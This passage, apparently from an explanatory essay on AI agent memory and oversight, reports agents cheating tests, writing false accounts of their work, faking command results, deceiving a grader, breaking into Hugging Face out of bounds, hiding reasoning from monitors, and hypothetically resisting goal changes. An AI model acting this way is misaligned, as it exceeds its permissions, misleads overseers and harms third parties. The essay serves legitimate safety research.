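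Editing the text and watching what the agent does can test both. Suppose an office assistant has a stored rule, "send invoices only after Dana approves them". Faced with an unapproved invoice, it writes, "Dana hasn't approved this, so I'll wait." Experimenters run the same situation 100 times in each of three versions. They need many runs because a model's behaviour varies by chance. The results might be:

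| Version | Times the agent sends the invoice |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 4 |
| Stored rule deleted before the session starts | 71 |
| "So I'll wait" changed to "so I'll send it now" | 6 |

These made-up results would mean that the stored rule controls the agent's behaviour and the sentence in its reasoning has little effect on it. A monitor that looked for "I'll send it now" would be of little use. If the last figure were 90, the sentence would be worth monitoring, at least in situations like this one.

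A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. If deleting the rule changed nothing, the model might have been ignoring it, or it might have learned the same caution in training, so that either the rule or the training was enough to make it cautious. The agent may also have copied the rule into a summary or another note, which would remain after the original was deleted. When a sentence is inserted into a model's reasoning, the model may disregard it because it doesn't sound like the model's own writing, even if the model would normally have followed what it wrote itself.

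Even when the experiment shows that stored text matters, it doesn't show that the model reads the text as a person would. A programming agent might have the note "make sure the tests pass before finishing". A person would take this as an instruction to fix the program, but a model that was rewarded in training for passing tests might take it as permission to change the tests. Deleting the note could change the agent's behaviour under either reading. To tell the readings apart, experimenters need a situation where they lead to different actions, such as a test that the agent can easily edit but can't honestly pass. Experimenters can also reword the note. If "check that the program works" produces different behaviour, the model is responding to something that people would treat as a detail.

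Reasoning text can become stored text when an agent saves an account of what it has done. Suppose an agent silently edits a test and then records, "Fixed the date bug; all tests pass." Later sessions will rely on that note, so it affects what the agent does next even though it is a false account of what the agent did before. The scaffold guarantees that later sessions can read the note, but not that the note is true.

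This makes the opacity argument only partly true of language agents. People can read an agent's memory and test how each entry affects what it does, but they often can't tell from its written reasoning why it took a particular action.

### The case for reading it anyway

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that reasoning text can be valuable even when it is incomplete. When a model cheats, its reasoning often contains explicit phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cases that are hard to spot from actions alone. Reading billions of weights directly is far less practical.

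The Google figures support this view even though they show the text getting worse. Suppose one in ten solutions was a shortcut at the start of the run, the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, and honest solutions never mentioned shortcuts.

| Chance that a solution is a shortcut | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the reasoning | 10% | 12.6% |
| After reading it and finding no mention of one | 1.2% | 5.0% |

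Reasoning with no admission of cheating was about four times weaker as evidence of honesty at the end than at the start, but reading the reasoning was still much better than not reading it. At either point, an admission is strong evidence of cheating, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, and would be weaker still for a model that was trying to avoid detection.

Model weights are also becoming easier to interpret. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and small classifiers called probes that detect it as the model runs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe could in principle catch a shortcut that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. But if developers penalised whatever the probe detected, training might favour models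 that cheat without triggering it, for the same reason that Google's penalty favoured models that didn't mention their shortcuts.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that some reasoning must appear in text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each word comes from a fixed number of processing steps. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the words already written, which serve as working memory, so the model needs to write out its reasoning for hard enough tasks. People can usually understand this text because the model learned language from them. However, the incriminating part of the reasoning may still not appear in the text, and some harmful actions need very little reasoning.

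Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acts also depends on how developers build the model. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can repeat some of its internal processing before it writes the next word. Google said Argon was harder to monitor than Google's earlier models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

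Some models can also change what their reasoning says when asked to. Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra is much better at this than its predecessors, while Google judged Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already unusually good at it, which makes Google's comparison less reassuring, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but it is harder to trust than a model that can't.

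Given these difficulties, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a more modest test than faithfulness, in which a language model rates whether people could follow the text and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish such ratings, along with a full set of faithfulness tests and a comparison of monitors that can read the reasoning with monitors that can't. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published the comparison, but none had published a full set of faithfulness tests.

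A model that needs less written reasoning within a session still needs a way to carry information to the next one. If its weights stay frozen between sessions, that information has to go through the memory store or other files, where people can look for it. They may not always understand it, because reasoning models sometimes develop a private shorthand. OpenAI added plain-language translations when it published reasoning from one group of misbehaving agents.

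## OpenAI's agent teams of July 2026: goals that spread through shared text

Agents can share text as well as store it. If one agent writes down an unwanted goal and others adopt it, the goal can spread without any change to a model's weights. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, worked together to cheat on a test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

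*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the week of 7–13 July from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### From one agent's question to a shared project

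The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model that OpenAI tested, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task could not be done as intended. It had noticed other agents using the same internal service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

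Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. They shared this belief and spent the next few days trying to deceive the grader, although OpenAI wasn't using one.

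The project soon spread beyond the agent that had started it. About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to its assignments.

### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

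Some agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. When one of them found a way in on 11 July, others abandoned their projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and about 700 joined in total.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

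| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program it had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

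The model labeled the main motive as understanding the grader in about 60 of the 100 cases, and as finding solutions or other agents' records in about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

For most agents, then, the attack was a means of passing the test. But some also helped the group at the expense of their own task. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs, because the results would be useful to others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to do the same. It reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero because it had already seen the flag improperly. This reasoning relied on the same mistaken belief about the grader.

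The agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely stopped an agent, though one refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that made it obeyed. Restraint could spread through the board too, but it seldom did. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

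### A record that people could read but didn't

Wijk and colleagues had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Their AI assistants traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had produced them, and another six to a particular agent or its script. The investigators could see which agent had started a project, which had taken it over and what reasons each had given.

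Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an action, but these agents wrote with unusual openness about cheating and deceiving the grader. A search found no sign that they had tried to disguise their reasoning.

The record of their actions was less reliable. Agents experimented with faking command results to make a cheat look legitimate, and at least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but subtle fakes would have been harder to find.

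The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of access to the model. It had powered about 5% of the agents on the board, and it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, and could remove non-public information from the published account.

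None of this readable text prevented the attack. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.

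XCON's maintainers read its rules but could not predict how the rules would interact. Here, the agents stated plainly in many of their messages what they were trying to do, but the people who could have stopped them either hadn't read the messages or hadn't understood their importance. An agent's text helps people control the agent only if someone with the authority to act reads it in time.

### How much of this came from training

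The models' weights stayed fixed during the test, but earlier training had prepared them for what they did. About 95% of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that cheating, which was sometimes rewarded, had increased, much as reward-seeking had in the o3 experiment. Some agents had also learned to contact one another through improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

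The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged agents in what they were doing without giving them a new aim.

The text around a model can still strongly affect what it does. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI replaced its simple research instructions with the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If text can suppress a trained habit this strongly, it may also be able to trigger one. However, the July incident had no comparison group that could show how much the messages contributed.

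### What one accepted cheat does to a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports such comparisons from 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and predictions were fixed in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, all running on released models whose weights did not change. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' submissions.

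Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. The table shows what happened when agents saw other agents' work.

| Agents | Cheated | Comparison group | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% | Saw only honest work | 4% |
| Saw an accepted cheat | 96% | Also saw that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
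| Had seen an accepted cheat, then got a new problem in the same conversation | 70% | Had seen an empty record before the new problem | 32% |
| Got a new problem and notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | Got notes from an agent that had seen an empty record | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | Had no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The results suggest that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows agents a method that works. The label on the cheat mattered, which suggests permission. When agents had no teammate's cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. But most agents still copied a cheat after an audit had rejected it, presumably because they now knew how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected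 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

The two rows about new problems bear most directly on whether agents acquire a lasting goal. The inclination to cheat carried over within a conversation, but it nearly disappeared when a fresh agent received only written notes. In the networks, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The cheating looks more like a habit tied to the situation than a goal the agents took with them. Stored notes can do more damage in other settings, as with the customer service agent that learned to give unjustified refunds.

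Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 20% cheated when an honest teammate posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, and 82% cheated when the same warning was about an accepted cheat.

A shared library can preserve a cheat for longer than a conversation can. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a flaw in the proof-checking program and saved it in its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

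### Longer memories and second thoughts about goals

The board at OpenAI operated for days, but developers want agents that can learn on the job for months. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) expects them to succeed because the economic incentive is so strong. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most office jobs, and an agent without lasting memory has the same limitation. Herd worries that an agent with lasting memory will pick up new beliefs and habits after its developers have tested it, so its alignment could change even if its weights don't.

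Herd also thinks that capable agents may start to reason about their own goals. An agent on a long task often has to ask what its current step is for. For example, it might be sorting customer reviews to find the genuine ones, so that it can judge a product for a user who asked it to. The next question is why it does what users ask. Its instructions may not answer this, because the answer lies in habits from training that neither the agent nor anyone else can read directly.

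The agent might conclude that its purpose is to do what its developers intended. It might instead decide that protecting people matters more than obeying them, and that it should stop them from taking risks. If it saves that conclusion, later sessions will start from it. It might also realise that future sessions could change its goals again, and try to prevent this, as Omohundro predicted advanced systems would.

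This would be a form of goal misgeneralization, but the new situation that exposed it could be one the agent had only imagined. Herd doesn't claim to know what agents would conclude, and by September 2025 had found no experiments that tested the question directly. The agents in July questioned whether their methods were ethical, but the published excerpts don't show them reconsidering why they should want to pass the test.

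DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that an agent's memory of its own past actions could help people monitor and control it, but would also make it better at planning, which brings new risks. Both effects appeared in July. Investigators got most of their account from the messages, which also let a new agent continue a cheating project without starting again.

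A goal can also persist in a summary. When a session grows too long, many scaffolds replace the full text with a short summary, from which the agent continues. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent's unwanted goals survived several such replacements, possibly because the summaries preserved mistaken assumptions.

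### Testing the incident against the definition of mesa-optimization

The July agents satisfy part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. They searched for ways to trick the grader, an objective no designer had written. But no process was selecting among many possible programs by their scores that week. The agents arrived at the objective by reasoning about how to pass an impossible task.

Soar creates temporary goals in a similar way when it reaches an impasse, but they disappear once they have served their purpose. The July agents posted their goal where others could adopt it, and some kept working on it when it could no longer help them pass.

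Training might have given the models a deeper objective, such as scoring well by any available means. If they searched for ways to achieve it, that objective would fit the definition, and tricking the grader would follow from it. The transcripts can't establish this, because a collection of trained habits, such as persistence, cheating and helping other agents, could produce the same behaviour.

Selection can also happen in a memory store. A system that keeps the notes that lead to high ratings and deletes the rest is a base optimizer. If one of the surviving notes stated a goal that nobody intended, and the agent planned how to achieve it, all three premises of the mesa-optimization argument would hold even with the weights frozen. All three do not hold together in any of the cases described here.

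Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes another way for a goal to spread. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to make later agents share it. In one hypothetical example, an agent comes to dislike how its company treats AI systems and leaves notes to make future copies care about this too. The goal spreads because agents that receive it pass it on, whether or not it improves any agent's score. This could produce the outcome that the mesa-optimization argument warns about, an agent that plans skilfully for something its designers never wanted, even though there is no base objective and therefore no mesa-optimization.

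This route may demand less of an agent than deceptive alignment does. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread* argues that a deceptive system must go undetected through most of its training and testing, whereas a goal that first appears during use may not have existed during testing. The post considers this route the most plausible near-term path to AI that consistently works against its developers, but still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

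### Finding a goal and deleting it

Developers can search an agent's memory store for an unwanted goal and delete it, but nobody knows how to find every unwanted goal in a network's weights. If the original model was safe, developers can also clear the agent's memory and start again. Redwood Research suggests keeping memories in plain language, dividing them into separate stores, deleting them periodically, and using a copy of the model that can't access them to check the agent's actions.

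Reviewers don't have to delete every note containing an unwanted goal to stop it from spreading. Suppose each such note leads agents to write an average of 1.5 more. One note would then lead to about 58 in the tenth round. If reviewers delete half of the notes before any agent reads them, the average falls to 0.75 and the goal dies out. Deleting slightly more than a third would be enough. But if each note led to ten more, reviewers would have to delete over 90%, and they would have to work quickly, since the July board attracted more than 50 agents in three hours.

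A comment under *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that selection among written memories will usually be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training has not produced a power-seeking goal, selection among memories probably won't either. The comment adds that this is less convincing if developers work hard to prevent such goals in training and do nothing afterwards.

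The reply depends on reviewers recognising the goal and being willing to report it, but an AI reviewer may come to agree with a persuasive note. Developers may also find that agents work better with memories stored as lists of numbers, which people can't read. Agents can leave text in shared code, messages and websites as well as in their official memory, so watching every channel would be expensive and could invade people's privacy.

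Deleting a goal also leaves in place whatever led an agent to write it. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using for an earlier message board, which erased everything they had posted. PHASEONE10841 started the new board two days later.
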